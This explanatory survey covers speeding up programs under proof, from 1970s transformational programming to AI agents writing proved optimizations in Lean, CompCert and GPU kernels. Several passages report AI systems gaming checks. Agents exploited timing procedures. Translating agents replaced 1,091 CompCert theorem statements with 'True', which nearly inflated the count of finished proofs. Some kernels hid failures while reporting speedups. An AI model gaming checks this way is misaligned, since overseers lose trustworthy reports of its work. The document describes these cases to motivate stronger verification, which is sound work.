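A program with a better proved bound can still run more slowly, as Ye and colleagues note, because such bounds often ignore constant factors. Suppose an old program takes n² steps of 1 nanosecond each, and a new one takes n log₂ n steps of 50 nanoseconds each. At n = 100, the old program takes 10 microseconds and the new one takes about 33.

| n | Old program | New program |
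|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 33 microseconds |
| 1,000 | 1,000 microseconds | 498 microseconds |

The new program has the better bound, but it is more than three times slower for 100 items. Whether it's worth installing depends on how large the inputs usually are, which no proof about the two programs can establish.

Even a real speedup may matter little if the program spends most of its time elsewhere. Doubling the speed of a function that takes 10% of the running time makes the whole program only about 5% faster. Regehr and colleagues used new mathematical functions to make small pieces of numerical code up to 2.2 times as fast, but the complete map projections that used such functions sped up by at most 5%.

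This uncertainty is tolerable for a proof gate because a wrong speed estimate does much less harm than a wrong equivalence claim. Regehr and colleagues chose which functions to build by assuming that an expert version would take a fifth as long to run as the obvious one. That was far too optimistic for sin(x/y), whose accurate version was so slow that their superoptimizer never used it. The mistake wasted some programming effort but didn't cause any program to give a wrong answer.

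Programmers can exploit this difference inside a verified compiler. *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (Monniaux, 2024) describes analyses that compare large trees. A fast test checks whether two trees are at the same memory address, which would mean they are equal. Trees at different addresses may also be equal, so the compiler then has to compare them piece by piece. The formal description of the test states only that "yes" means equal, so a "no" for equal trees slows the compiler but can't make it incorrect.

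A gate can therefore require a proof of equivalence but only measurements of speed. If the new program is slower on real work, the operator can restore the old one, and the results will be the same throughout. An agent rewarded for speed may still learn to exploit flaws in the timing procedure, as Ye and colleagues report of earlier optimization systems, but if the equivalence proof is sound, the agent gains only a false speedup. The gate also needs a time limit, because an equivalent program can be too slow to be useful.

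This reasoning fails where time is part of correct behaviour. If a flight controller has to respond within 10 milliseconds, a program that produces the same outputs but misses that deadline is faulty. The gate then also has to require a proved time bound, which adds the model of the processor to the trusted base.

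## What became of the hope to improve programs by correct rewrites alone?

Compilers mostly keep the programmer's algorithm and speed up its details. In the 1970s, some researchers hoped to go much further with equally safe steps. A programmer would write the clearest possible program, however slow, then make it efficient through a series of rewrites that each preserve its meaning. This became known as transformational programming. *A Semantic Approach to Automatic Program Improvement* (Darlington, 1972) begins with the observation that the programs easiest to write and understand are often not the most efficient. In 1977, Darlington and Rod Burstall published the best-known set of rules for turning clear programs into efficient ones.

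### Six rules and an idea

Their programs are sets of equations. This one computes Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it:

```
f(0)   = 1
f(1)   = 1
f(n+2) = f(n+1) + f(n)
```

The program is clear but very slow. To compute f(30) it calls f(29) and f(28), and f(29) then calls f(28) again. Every chain of calls ends at f(0) or f(1), which return 1, and every other call adds two results. The final result, 1,346,269, is therefore also the number of calls that return 1. Adding those ones together takes another 1,346,268 calls, for a total of 2,692,537.

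| Rule | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Define | Add an equation for a new function |
| Instantiate | Put a value or pattern, such as 0 or n+1, in place of a variable |
| Unfold | Replace a call with the function's definition |
| Fold | Replace an expression that matches a definition with a call |
| Abstract | Name parts of an expression, so that the program computes each only once |
| Apply a law | Use a fact about built-in operations, such as x + y = y + x |

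To speed up the program, we define a function g that returns two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, and then look for equations that compute g without calling f:

```
g(n)   = (f(n+1), f(n))                               define

g(0)   = (f(1), f(0))                                 instantiate
       = (1, 1)                                       unfold

g(n+1) = (f(n+2), f(n+1))                             instantiate
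       = (f(n+1) + f(n), f(n+1))                      unfold
       = (u + v, u) where (u, v) = (f(n+1), f(n))     abstract
       = (u + v, u) where (u, v) = g(n)               fold
```

Abstracting and folding the third equation for f in the same way gives f(n+2) = u + v, where (u, v) = g(n). The new program computes f(30) by calling g(28), which calls g(27), and so on down to g(0). That makes 30 calls, including the one to f(30).

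The rules allow us to define g, but they don't show that g is worth defining. Researchers called such a definition a "eureka". According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the user of the 1977 system had to supply the eurekas, and finding them automatically remained future work.

Later researchers found strategies for common cases. *Rules and Strategies for Program Transformation*, by Pettorossi and Proietti, describes tupling, which groups calls that repeat the same work, as g does, and composition, which merges two functions when one uses the other's result. Composition can turn a program that lists the even numbers in some data and then adds them up into one that adds each even number as it finds it, without building the list. But the strategies still leave choices. In a program for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, many groups of calls share work, and only some of them lead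 to a program that makes one recursive call at a time.

### When folding goes wrong

Folding can also ruin a program. Suppose f(n) = n + 1. The right side matches the definition of f, so the fold rule lets us replace it with f(n), which gives f(n) = f(n). This equation is true, but as a program it never finishes. Replacing part of a program with an equivalent part is normally safe, but here n + 1 and f(n) are equal only because of the definition that the fold removed.

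The rules therefore guarantee only partial equivalence, which means that if the new program finishes, its result is right. Pettorossi and Proietti say that we should also check that it finishes whenever the old program does. This is easy for the Fibonacci program, because each call to g has a smaller argument than the one before, and g(0) makes no calls.

Other repairs restrict folding itself. Kott's method counts unfolds and folds, and allows a fold only after enough unfolding. Improvement theory, which compares programs by their number of steps, requires that no replacement add steps in any surrounding program. The new program then finishes whenever the old one did. Replacing n + 1 with f(n), which caused the endless loop, adds a call, so this condition forbids it. In the Fibonacci derivation, unfolding f(n+2) removes a call, which makes up for the call to g(n) that the fold adds.

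### What the rules cannot reach

*How powerful are folding/unfolding transformations* (Zhu, 1994) proved that there is a limit to the speedups obtainable this way, contrary to what many researchers had believed. The limit concerns the depth of recursion, which is the length of the longest chain of calls in which each waits for the next to return.

One unfold can at most halve the depth of calls a program needs, and none of the other rules reduces it. A derivation with k unfolds can therefore reduce the depth by a factor of at most 2ᵏ, however large the input and whatever eureka definitions it uses.

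A linear search, which checks the entries of a table one by one, may go a million calls deep in a table of a million entries. If the table is in order, a binary search halves the remaining part each time and needs only about 20 levels. The ratio of the two depths grows with the size of the table, so no derivation can turn the first program into the second. For the same reason, the rules cannot turn insertion sort into merge sort. The Fibonacci example stays within the limit because the slow and fast programs reach the same depth, at most 30 levels, even though the slow one makes millions of calls.

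Zhu's theorem also implies that the rules cannot turn a recursive program for 1 + 2 + … + n into n(n+1)/2, since the depth would fall from n to a constant. The proof that the two are equal uses induction, which is not one of the six rules. Ye and colleagues' AI agents could make this kind of replacement because Lean accepts any valid proof.

### What the larger projects delivered

In 1975, Fritz Bauer and Klaus Samelson's group in Munich began the Computer-aided, Intuition-guided Programming (CIP) project, in which people supplied the ideas and the computer helped carry them out. *The School of Squiggol*, Gibbons's history of related work, describes CIP's "wide-spectrum" language, which could express both abstract specifications and efficient programs, so a whole derivation could be written in one language. The project produced many worked derivations, but its approach did not become an ordinary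 way of writing software. A later system from CIP member Helmuth Partsch, described in the University of Ulm's *Program transformation / Ultra*, was still an interactive prototype.

In California, Robert Balzer's group worked on what it called transformational implementation. The group's specification language, Gist, imitated the way people describe systems in English. A specification could require that a program never send anyone two copies of a message, without including a method for preventing duplicates. Feather (1984), in *Specification and Transformation*, reported that this brought specifications closer to what people meant but moved them as far as possible from runnable programs.

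Gist specifications were also hard to read. The group built a tool that paraphrased them in English, and even experienced users found it helpful for locating errors. In *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Balzer (1985) argued that, besides a compiler, automatic programming requires obtaining the specification, confirming that it is the intended one, and interactively translating it into a form that a compiler can handle.

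Lambert Meertens, in Amsterdam, began by refining conventional programs step by step, much like what others later developed into the refinement calculus. Meertens solved most of the test problems this way but gave up the approach, and explained why with the example of finding the oldest person in the Netherlands. One program merges all the municipal registers and searches the result. Another finds the oldest person in each municipality and then compares them. A catalogue large enough to include the rewrite from the first program to the second would be unmanageable, and the rewrite can fail if a municipality has no inhabitants.

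Meertens concluded that success depended mainly on finding the right theorems. The one needed here is that the maximum of two sets combined is the larger of their maxima. Meertens and Richard Bird later developed a compact notation and a collection of such theorems, known as the Bird–Meertens formalism.

Its best-known derivation finds the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. In 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −9, 2, the best run is 4, −1, 6, with a sum of 9. The obvious program tries every run. To do better, suppose that the runs ending at one position have sums 0, s₁, s₂ and so on, where 0 stands for the empty run. If the next number is x, the best sum ending there is

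max(0, 0 + x, s₁ + x, s₂ + x, …) = max(0, max(0, s₁, s₂, …) + x).

This holds because adding x to every number in a set also adds x to its maximum. The program can therefore make a single pass through the list, storing only the best sum ending at the current position and the largest such sum so far. Here the best sum ending at each position goes 3, 0, 4, 3, 9, 0, 2.

Gibbons reports that enthusiasm started to fade after Bird and Oege de Moor published *The Algebra of Programming* in 1997, partly because the unusual symbols made the work inaccessible to newcomers. Many optimization problems seemed to need the book's relation-based method, but it was too complicated for most readers and even for the people writing the derivations.

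KIDS, a system that Douglas Smith developed at the Kestrel Institute, produced the most practical results. Its user first writes down the concepts and laws of a field, then writes a specification, and then picks a type of algorithm, such as divide-and-conquer, from a menu. KIDS helps fit the algorithm to the problem. The user then points at expressions to optimize, and most of these optimizations run automatically in a few seconds.

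In *Transformational Approach to Transportation Scheduling*, Smith and Parra (1993) used KIDS to build programs that assign military cargo and passengers to planes and ships. These programs add one item at a time to a partial schedule. They are fast because they use tests derived from the specification to detect early when a schedule cannot work. Suppose a plane can first leave at hour 0 and a round trip takes 10 hours. Its second trip cannot leave before hour 10, so if the cargo for that trip must leave by hour 8, the program can abandon the schedule at once.

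One such program scheduled 15,460 movements in 71 seconds of processor time. Smith and Parra knew of no other scheduler for this military data format that came within orders of magnitude of that speed, although theirs ignored loading rates and port characteristics. Burstein and Smith's *ITAS* describes a prototype airlift scheduler for the US Air Force that they built largely with KIDS. Smith and Green's *Toward Practical Applications of Software Synthesis* (1996) argued that such tools could succeed by producing fast algorithms, not only by serving uses where software must be free of errors.

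### Why full automation did not arrive

The hardest problem was choosing the steps. If ten rewrites are possible at each point, there are 10²⁰ different sequences of 20 rewrites. Feather (1979), in *A System for Developing Programs by Transformation*, expected this "combinatorial explosion" to defeat full automation on larger programs and built a system that the user guides. An automatic system cannot discard every step that makes the code slower, because the slower version may lead to a much faster one. Pettorossi and Proietti noted that no general theory dealt with this situation satisfactorily. The define rule makes the choice even harder because it allows infinitely many new functions.

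By 1984 Feather called the process "automated, not automatic" and gave several reasons. General techniques sometimes produced code that was too slow, while the special ones did not apply. Combining the best implementation of each part did not always give the best program. Trying to implement a specification often showed that it should change.

David Barstow, another proponent, worked on programs that interpret measurements from oil wells. In *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, he concluded that knowledge of the application field mattered at least as much as deduction and knowledge of programming. Users of KIDS also had to formalize such knowledge before they could derive anything.

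Around 2000, Feather looked back in *Program Transformation* and put much of the blame on the advocates' own ambitions. They had designed ever more expressive specification languages and put off the problem of turning specifications into efficient code. The successes Feather knew best had limited aims. James Boyle translated programs written in known languages, for example from pure Lisp into Fortran, through many small automatic steps. Smith built each solution around a single well-known type of algorithm.

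Most of these explanations imply that more knowledge or better guidance would have helped, and for examples like Fibonacci it would have. But Zhu's theorem shows that Burstall and Darlington's rules could not produce some of the best improvements, however well anyone chose the steps. The work of writing specifications, by contrast, largely disappears when an existing program serves as the specification.

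### What survives

Compilers now apply many of these rewrites automatically where the choice is simple. Inlining, for example, is a form of unfolding. Haskell's main compiler also removes many intermediate lists, as the composition strategy did for the sum of even numbers.

Partial evaluation specializes a program to inputs that are known in advance. Suppose power(x, 0) = 1 and power(x, n+1) = x × power(x, n). If n is always 3, unfolding gives x × x × x × 1, and the law x × 1 = x removes the final 1. The known input largely determines which calls to unfold. A partial evaluator can also specialize itself, as a later section explains.

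Supercompilation also folds, so it can produce new recursive functions. Hamilton and Sørensen point out in *Local Driving in Higher-Order Positive Supercompilation via the Ω-theorem* that such a method should always stop, produce fast programs and be fast itself, but that these aims conflict.

Fiat, a library for the proof assistant Rocq, continues the work on deriving programs from specifications. Its users write scripts that refine a specification into a program, and Rocq checks every step. As in Smith's work, the scripts succeed because each handles one kind of problem. The related project Fiat Cryptography generates arithmetic routines for encryption, some of which are used in Google's Chrome browser.

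Equality saturation addresses the problem that the order of rewrites can affect the result. For example, an optimizer given (a × 2)/2 over the whole numbers might first replace a × 2 with the shift a << 1, which is usually faster. The rule (x × y)/y = x then no longer matches, so the optimizer misses the best answer, a. Equality saturation avoids this by keeping every version in an E-graph, the data structure that Denali used. It applies all the rules until they add nothing new or it reaches a time or size limit, and only then uses a cost model to pick the best version. The open-source library egg, from 2021, made this technique fast and easy to use for many languages.

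The limit matters in practice because even simple laws, such as x + y = y + x and (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), can make the graph enormous. Equality saturation also explores only what follows from its rules. The programmer no longer has to choose the order of the rewrites, but someone still has to think of a function like g. AI agents have begun to supply such ideas.

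## Can AI agents write both the faster program and the proof?

Ye and colleagues gave an agent a function f, written in Lean, and asked it for a faster function g with a proof that f = g. The agent was GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model running in the coding tool Codex. It could work on the function and the proof in any order and use Lean's error messages to revise either one.

The 189 functions came from Verina, a collection of small programming tasks whose solutions were written more for correctness than for speed. The agent found a faster version with a valid proof for 135 functions on the first attempt. A second attempt at the other 54 added 21 more, for a total of 156. If the remaining 33 count as unchanged, the geometric mean speedup was 1.851-fold and the median was 1.117-fold. A minority of large gains raised the mean; 38 functions became more than twice as fast.

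Some large gains needed only simple proofs. One function built a sequence of numbers by appending to a list, which takes longer as the list grows. The agent's version performed the same steps on an array and ran 125 times as fast. The proof only had to match each array to the corresponding list. Another function looked for an element that makes up more than half of a list, and counted every element before checking any totals. The agent's version was 3.74 times as fast because it stopped as soon as one count passed half the length, but the proof needed the extra fact that two different elements cannot both make up more than half of the list.

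### Replacing a search with a table

One Verina task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the most numbers we can pick, from left to right, so that each is larger than the one before. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the answer is 3, which we can get by picking 1, 2 and 5.

The original function considers both taking and skipping each number. Let best(L, p) be the most numbers we can still pick from the list L if the last number we took was p:

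```
best(empty list, p)    = 0
best(x then rest, p)   = the larger of
                             best(rest, p)            skip x
                             1 + best(rest, x)        take x, allowed only if x > p
```

At the start there is no p, so any number is allowed. If the list is increasing, both choices are available at every number, so the function explores 2ⁿ branches for a list of n numbers. For 30 numbers, that is more than a billion branches.

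The agent's version works backwards and stores the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts at each number. To compute each length, it takes the greatest length stored for any later, larger number and adds 1.

| Number | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest subsequence starting here | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The answer is the greatest length in the table. For 30 numbers, the function looks at table entries fewer than 500 times.

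To prove the two functions equal, the agent had to relate the table to the recursive search. Let query(T, p) be the greatest length in table T among entries whose number is larger than p, or 0 if there are none. The agent proved this lemma:

query(table(L), p) = best(L, p) for every list L and every p.

The proof is by induction on the list. Both sides are 0 for an empty list. For a list that starts with x, the table has one new entry, for x, with length 1 + query(table(rest), x). If x > p, the query returns the larger of that length and query(table(rest), p). By the induction hypothesis, these two values equal 1 + best(rest, x) and best(rest, p), which are the two options in the original function. If x is not larger than p, both functions ignore it.

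The final theorem covers only the start of the search, when there is no p. The agent could not have proved it by induction in that form, because taking x leads to a search in which p is x, so it had to find the more general lemma first. The new function processed the 261 timing inputs in 0.32 milliseconds instead of 1.42 seconds, which is about 4,468 times as fast.

### When the agent knows the test inputs

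An equality proof stops an agent from storing the answers to known test inputs and returning nonsense for everything else. The agent can still treat some inputs specially, provided it handles the others correctly. Suppose g is a fast function that is right only when a condition P holds, for example when a list is already sorted. The agent proves that P(x) implies f(x) = g(x), and then builds

h(x) = g(x) if P(x) holds, and f(x) otherwise.

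This function equals f on every input, and the only extra work is checking P. In one application, the agent added a shortcut for raising 10 to the power 0, which made that function 9.29 times as fast on a benchmark that included this case.

An agent could abuse the same construction to inflate a program's measured speed. If it knew the timing inputs, it could store the correct answers for those inputs and run the old code on all others. The program would be provably correct and look very fast, but it would be no faster on new inputs. Ye and colleagues therefore kept the timing inputs hidden, even though revealing them could not have led to wrong answers.

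### From functions to applications

Few real applications use Lean, so Ye and colleagues had agents translate 40 existing programs into it from C, C++, Go and Rust. The translations passed 88% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. All later proofs compare new Lean code with old Lean code, so any mistake in a translation carries over into the new code.

In 17 of the translated applications, the agent chose which functions to speed up and produced 92 proved rewrites. These functions became 1.864 times as fast on average. Ye and colleagues also timed the complete applications on 51 tasks, and they ran only 1.120 times as fast on average.

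Amdahl's law explains the difference. If a share p of a program's running time becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With s = 1.864, an overall speedup of 1.120 requires p to be about 0.23. This means that if every rewrite had gained the average amount, the rewritten functions would have accounted for about 23% of the original running time. Even reducing that 23% to nothing would have made the applications only 1.30 times as fast. This estimate is rough because the individual speedups varied, but it suggests that choosing the right functions matters as much as speeding them up. The agent chose them by reading the code, without measuring where each application spent its time. It also had to skip functions that read or write files, because Lean does not define what those operations do.

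Most of the optimized Lean code was still slower than the original C, C++, Go or Rust, with only 15 of the 92 functions and 3 of the 51 tasks running faster. On average, tasks in the translated applications took 7.6 times as long as in the originals before the proved rewrites and 6.8 times as long after them.

When the Lean version was faster than the original, the original was often doing unnecessary work. For example, one Go program cleaned up the same search tags again for every document it searched. The Lean translation at first did the same, and ran at 0.37 times the speed of the Go code. After the agent moved the cleanup out of the loop, the Lean version ran at 2.01 times the speed of the Go code, though a Go programmer could have made the same change.

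### Leaving the proof to an automatic checker

A language model can also propose a rewrite and leave the proof to a solver-based checker such as Alive2. This is simpler than writing a proof in Lean, as the model does in Trivet, but we can then accept only rewrites that the checker can verify.

In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rewrite 149 loops to process eight numbers at a time. The system tested each rewrite on random arrays and gave the model up to ten attempts. For 125 loops, the model produced a version that passed. Alive2 then proved 57 of these correct, found errors in 37 and could not decide the other 31. So at least 29.6% of the rewrites that passed the tests were wrong.

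One of the wrong rewrites was of a loop that reads an element of array c only if the matching element of b is zero or negative. GPT-4's version always reads eight elements of c and then discards the ones it doesn't need. This can read past the end of c if c is shorter than the other arrays, but the random tests did not reveal the problem.

Besides Alive2's limit on loop iterations, the 57 proofs depend on assumptions, including that the number of iterations is a multiple of the number the new loop handles at once and that the arrays do not overlap in memory. If the original loop computes a[i] = b[i] + 1 and b starts one element before a, each pass reads the number that the previous pass wrote. The new loop reads eight old numbers at once, so it gives a different result. A proof gate would have to establish that such assumptions hold before accepting the rewrite.

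In *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization*, Kwon, Shin and colleagues (2026) handle undecided cases by adding checks that run with the program. In tests on 151 loops, this increased vectorization coverage by 13.9% over LLVM and 10.6% over GCC.

Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, used Alive2 both to train a small language model, Qwen-3B, and to check its output. They rewarded the model for rewrites that Alive2 could prove correct and trained it on Alive2's explanations of its mistakes. In the last stage, they rewarded it for producing faster code. The table shows the results for 4,386 functions excluded from the training data.

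| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct, code changed | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Proved correct, but only a copy of the input | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Wrong behaviour | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Undecided | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Before training, 73.2% of the outputs were correct, but mostly because the model had returned the program unchanged. The share of outputs with wrong behaviour rose slightly during training because the model changed far more programs. Among valid, changed programs that Alive2 could decide, the error rate fell from about 20% to 6%. The system keeps the old code whenever Alive2 does not accept the new code, so these errors lose a possible speedup without making the program incorrect.

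The trained model's code was an estimated 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, based on instruction delays, compared with 2.39 times for the LLVM pass it had learned to imitate. The model did better than the pass on 20.1% of the functions, and choosing the faster version for each function gave a 17% gain over the pass alone.

Fang and colleagues used only functions for which Alive2 could prove LLVM's own optimization correct, which helps explain why so few cases remained undecided. Alive2's earlier tests on whole applications left more than three quarters of the cases undecided.

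A model can pass an equivalence check by changing too little of the program. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a language model that learned to imitate Wyvern, an optimizer that delays computations until the program needs their results. Alive2 checked the model's rewrites. The model generally made the same changes as Wyvern or fewer. The mean running time of its programs was 97% higher than that of Wyvern's, although 9.8% of them ran faster.

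Other systems accept rewrites on weaker evidence. T-LLM combines a tool that checks all runs up to a fixed length with a language model judge. Ye and colleagues cite a false-acceptance rate of 33.8% for it. *KernelAudit* (2026) found that 51.7% to 66.9% of the graphics-processor programs accepted by various checking tools were wrong.

### Proving the wrong theorem

Lean checks that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem is the one we wanted. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the theorem is always that the new function equals the old one, which is easy to inspect. Their acceptance procedure also stops the agent from adding definitions that would change what "equals" means. A compiler's correctness theorem is much harder to inspect because it relies on definitions of two programming languages, computer arithmetic and memory.

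Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they ported the verified part of CompCert from Rocq to Lean. One expert directed many agents working in parallel, and the port took about six weeks. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most of the proofs for later. They recorded 4,908 proof obligations and proved them all. The expert sent 1,071 messages, mostly to organize the work, and only three suggested a technical approach. Leroy's first version of CompCert had taken about three person-years, but the agents had the existing Rocq proofs to guide them.

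Before most of the proof work began, separate agents compared the translated definitions and statements with the originals. Their first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that the translating agents had replaced with "True", a valid Lean statement with a trivial proof. The project had compiled without errors, but its main build file included none of the translated modules. Without the audit, the agents could have reported more than a thousand proofs that established nothing about the compiler.

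Auditing and repairing the translation took 11 broad rounds and accounted for about 59% of the text the models read and wrote. Two mistakes remained when the agents started on the proofs. One theorem about floating-point numbers lacked two necessary assumptions, and a faulty conversion between number formats could turn 1.0 into 0. Each mistake made a statement false, and the agents proved it false in Lean by constructing a counterexample.

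Mistakes like these tend to be noticed because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak, such as "True", is easier to prove, so someone has to compare it with what the theorem was supposed to establish.

There is no proof that the Lean and Rocq versions of CompCert are the same. Wang and colleagues compiled 18,807 programs with both versions, with optimization turned on, and found that the intermediate code was identical after each of nine stages. But these tests compare the two compilers, not the definitions of C that their theorems use. If the Lean definition treated too many programs as undefined, the theorem would guarantee less and every test would still pass. The audits are the main protection against this, and they were incomplete. In the last round, 25 of the 166 parts of the project had no accepted result, and the expert waived the remaining planned checks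 after a limited repair.

The port also changes the trusted base. Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime replace those of Rocq and OCaml. Users must also trust new, unproved code that passes programs between the Lean compiler and the parts of CompCert still in OCaml.

### One day of work on a verified compiler

Wang and colleagues then asked agents to make the compiler produce faster programs while keeping its correctness theorem. GPT-6-astra worked on the Lean version for 24 active hours without human help, and on the Rocq version for the same time in a separate campaign.

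In Lean, the agent added three optimizations with new proofs. One copies the body of a loop several times, and another copies code after a branch so that the compiler can specialize each path. These two share one proof, whose simulation relation matches every original instruction to all its copies. The proof holds for any choice of which copies to run, so the agent could adjust that choice without redoing the proof.

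The third optimization swaps neighbouring instructions that do not affect each other, such as a = x + 1 and b = y × 2. After one step, the old program has computed a and the new one has computed b, so their states do not match until after the second step. The simulation relation therefore has to include this halfway point. If another part of the program jumps directly to the second instruction, the swap would make that jump run an instruction it used to skip. The agent avoided this by making a separate copy of the swapped pair and leaving the original in place for such jumps.

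On 29 small test programs, code from the final Lean compiler took 11.7% less time than code from the original CompCert. The Rocq campaign reduced the time by 2.3% and added no new proved optimizations. The next table adds ten tests based on larger programs and gives all times relative to the original CompCert.

| Compiler | Running time of compiled programs | Compilation time |
|---|---|---|
| Original CompCert | 1.000 | 1.000 |
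| Rocq version after the campaign | 0.977 | 1.054 |
| Lean version, first release | 1.000 | 2.046 |
| Lean version, start of campaign | 0.982 | 1.728 |
| Lean version after the campaign | 0.895 | 2.054 |

The Lean version already had a small advantage when the campaign began, and the agent reduced running time by about 9% from that point. The final compiler took twice as long to compile programs as the original CompCert, but most of that slowdown came from the port. The agent's changes added about 19%.

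It is unclear how much of the difference between the campaigns is due to Lean. GPT-6-astra ran only one campaign in each language, and some of the test inputs differed. It completed 106 full builds of modified compilers in Lean and 40 in Rocq, a gap that may reflect the model's skill with Lean or the way each project was organized. The agents also measured their progress on the programs that Wang and colleagues used for the final comparison, so the gains may be smaller on programs the agents had never seen.

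In Lean, two other models, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1, reduced running time on the small tests by 5.0% and 2.3%. Both did so by changing the rules for when to apply existing optimizations, which required no new proofs. A bad rule in one of DeepSeek's intermediate versions arranged blocks of code in an order that a validator rejected, so that version could not compile the database SQLite, but it did not produce a wrong program.

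In Wang and colleagues' measurements on the 29 small programs, code from GCC 15.2 took about 20% less time than code from the original CompCert. The improved Lean version closed a little more than half of that gap.

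## Can the software that trains and runs neural networks be sped up under proof?

A trained neural network is a function with many fixed parameters. To compute it, software combines the parameters with an input on a graphics processor (GPU) or a similar chip. A kernel is a program that performs one step of this work, such as multiplying two matrices. A computation graph specifies how results pass between steps, and in a language model a decoding procedure turns the network's outputs into text. Engineers can rewrite all this code without changing the parameters, so the old code can serve as the specification for the new code.

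### AI systems that speed up their own training

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent, built on Gemini language models, that proposes programs, scores them automatically and develops the best ones further. The agent found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, which made a Gemini kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the original training time. The agent also sped up FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. Language models use this kernel to relate the words of a text to each other.

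A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the agent to design its next AI chips. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The model's quality also improved, so the changes altered its behaviour as well as its training speed.

Other agents now write kernels from scratch. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes three award-winning entries that contain no human-written kernel code. Cursor, which makes coding tools, ran its agents for three weeks on 235 kernel problems and achieved a mean speedup of 38%. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) reports kernels 4.40 times as fast as a benchmark's reference versions. Its system ran over a thousand agents at once, but the rate at which it could make reliable measurements limited the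 search.

### What tests miss

The usual test runs a new kernel and a trusted one on a few random inputs and accepts the new one if the outputs are close. The benchmark KernelBench draws five inputs, all with the same dimensions, according to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026). A kernel that mishandles the end of an array can pass such a test if the error doesn't occur at the tested length.

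The 39.5% failure rate that Ye and colleagues cite comes from Shah and Shrestha's *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026). They examined 2,638 AI-written kernels from a public dataset. Each had a recorded speedup, which they took as evidence that the original system had accepted it. They varied the dimensions, repeated runs, and tried inputs containing infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0). Of these kernels, 1,043 failed in ways that rounding could not explain.

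In 868 of the 1,043 failing kernels, the output had NaN or infinity in the wrong places, typically because the kernel had replaced them with ordinary numbers. Without the check for this, the failure rate falls from 39.5% to 8.7%. A NaN during training often means that something has gone wrong, and a kernel that hides it lets training continue with corrupted data. Some users, though, may not care how a kernel handles NaN.

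Some errors also make a kernel look fast. One kernel in the audit returned the same block of memory on every call. Its recorded speedup was 4.04-fold, but a later call could overwrite an earlier result. Shah and Shrestha also cite kernels from two other systems, CUDA-L1 and Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, that exploited the timing procedure. Some reused an output buffer, some took advantage of a fixed input, and some returned an object that postponed the computation. An equivalence proof would catch wrong answers, but it would not catch postponed computation that still gives the right answer.

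Human-written kernels have bugs too. In *Racer*, Vu and Tan (2026) checked 2,408 production kernels and found 82 bugs. They estimate that even an ideal tester comparing outputs could have detected only 47 of them. One kernel stored s = 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε a small constant, and later computed v as 1/s² + ε instead of 1/s² − ε, which gave v + 2ε. If v is 1 and ε is 0.00001, the result is 1.00002, well within the usual tolerance. Testers can't remove the tolerance, because correct kernels also give slightly different results.

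### Addition that depends on the order

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. In the 32-bit format, the numbers just below 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer has to round anything in between. Adding 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 therefore gives two different answers:

```
(100,000,000 + −100,000,000) + 1  =  0 + 1                       =  1
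100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1)  =  100,000,000 + −100,000,000  =  0
```

In the second line, −99,999,999 rounds to −100,000,000. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that regrouping the numbers can change the sum. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and adds up their partial results, so dividing the work differently usually regroups the numbers. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues note in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) that optimized kernels almost never match the original bit for bit.

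One response is to prove the kernels equal over the real numbers, treating every operation as exact. Consider softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. Fast kernels subtract the largest number, M, from every input:

e^(xᵢ) / Σ e^(xⱼ) = e^(xᵢ − M) / Σ e^(xⱼ − M)

The two sides are equal over the reals because the factor e^(−M) cancels, but they can differ on a real machine. If the inputs are 100 and 100, e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the left side becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN, while the right side gives the correct answer, 0.5. Since equality works in both directions, a proof gate that requires only equality over the reals would also let an agent replace the right side with the left.

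Another response is to prove a bound on the error. Without overflow, each 32-bit addition returns the exact sum times (1 + δ), where δ is between −2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴. Adding n numbers in any order therefore gives an error of at most about

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

For 1,000 positive numbers, this guarantees a relative error below 0.006%. For the three numbers above, the bound is about 24, which is too large to be useful when the sum is 1. In a whole network, errors also pass through later layers, which can magnify them. Ye and colleagues suggest error bounds as an extension of their method but warn that a loose bound could allow a rewrite to drop behaviour that other code needs.

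Proofs of equality over the real numbers and proofs of error bounds work well together. If every version of a kernel equals the original over the reals, we can bound each version's error against the same exact result, so the errors don't accumulate over a long series of rewrites.

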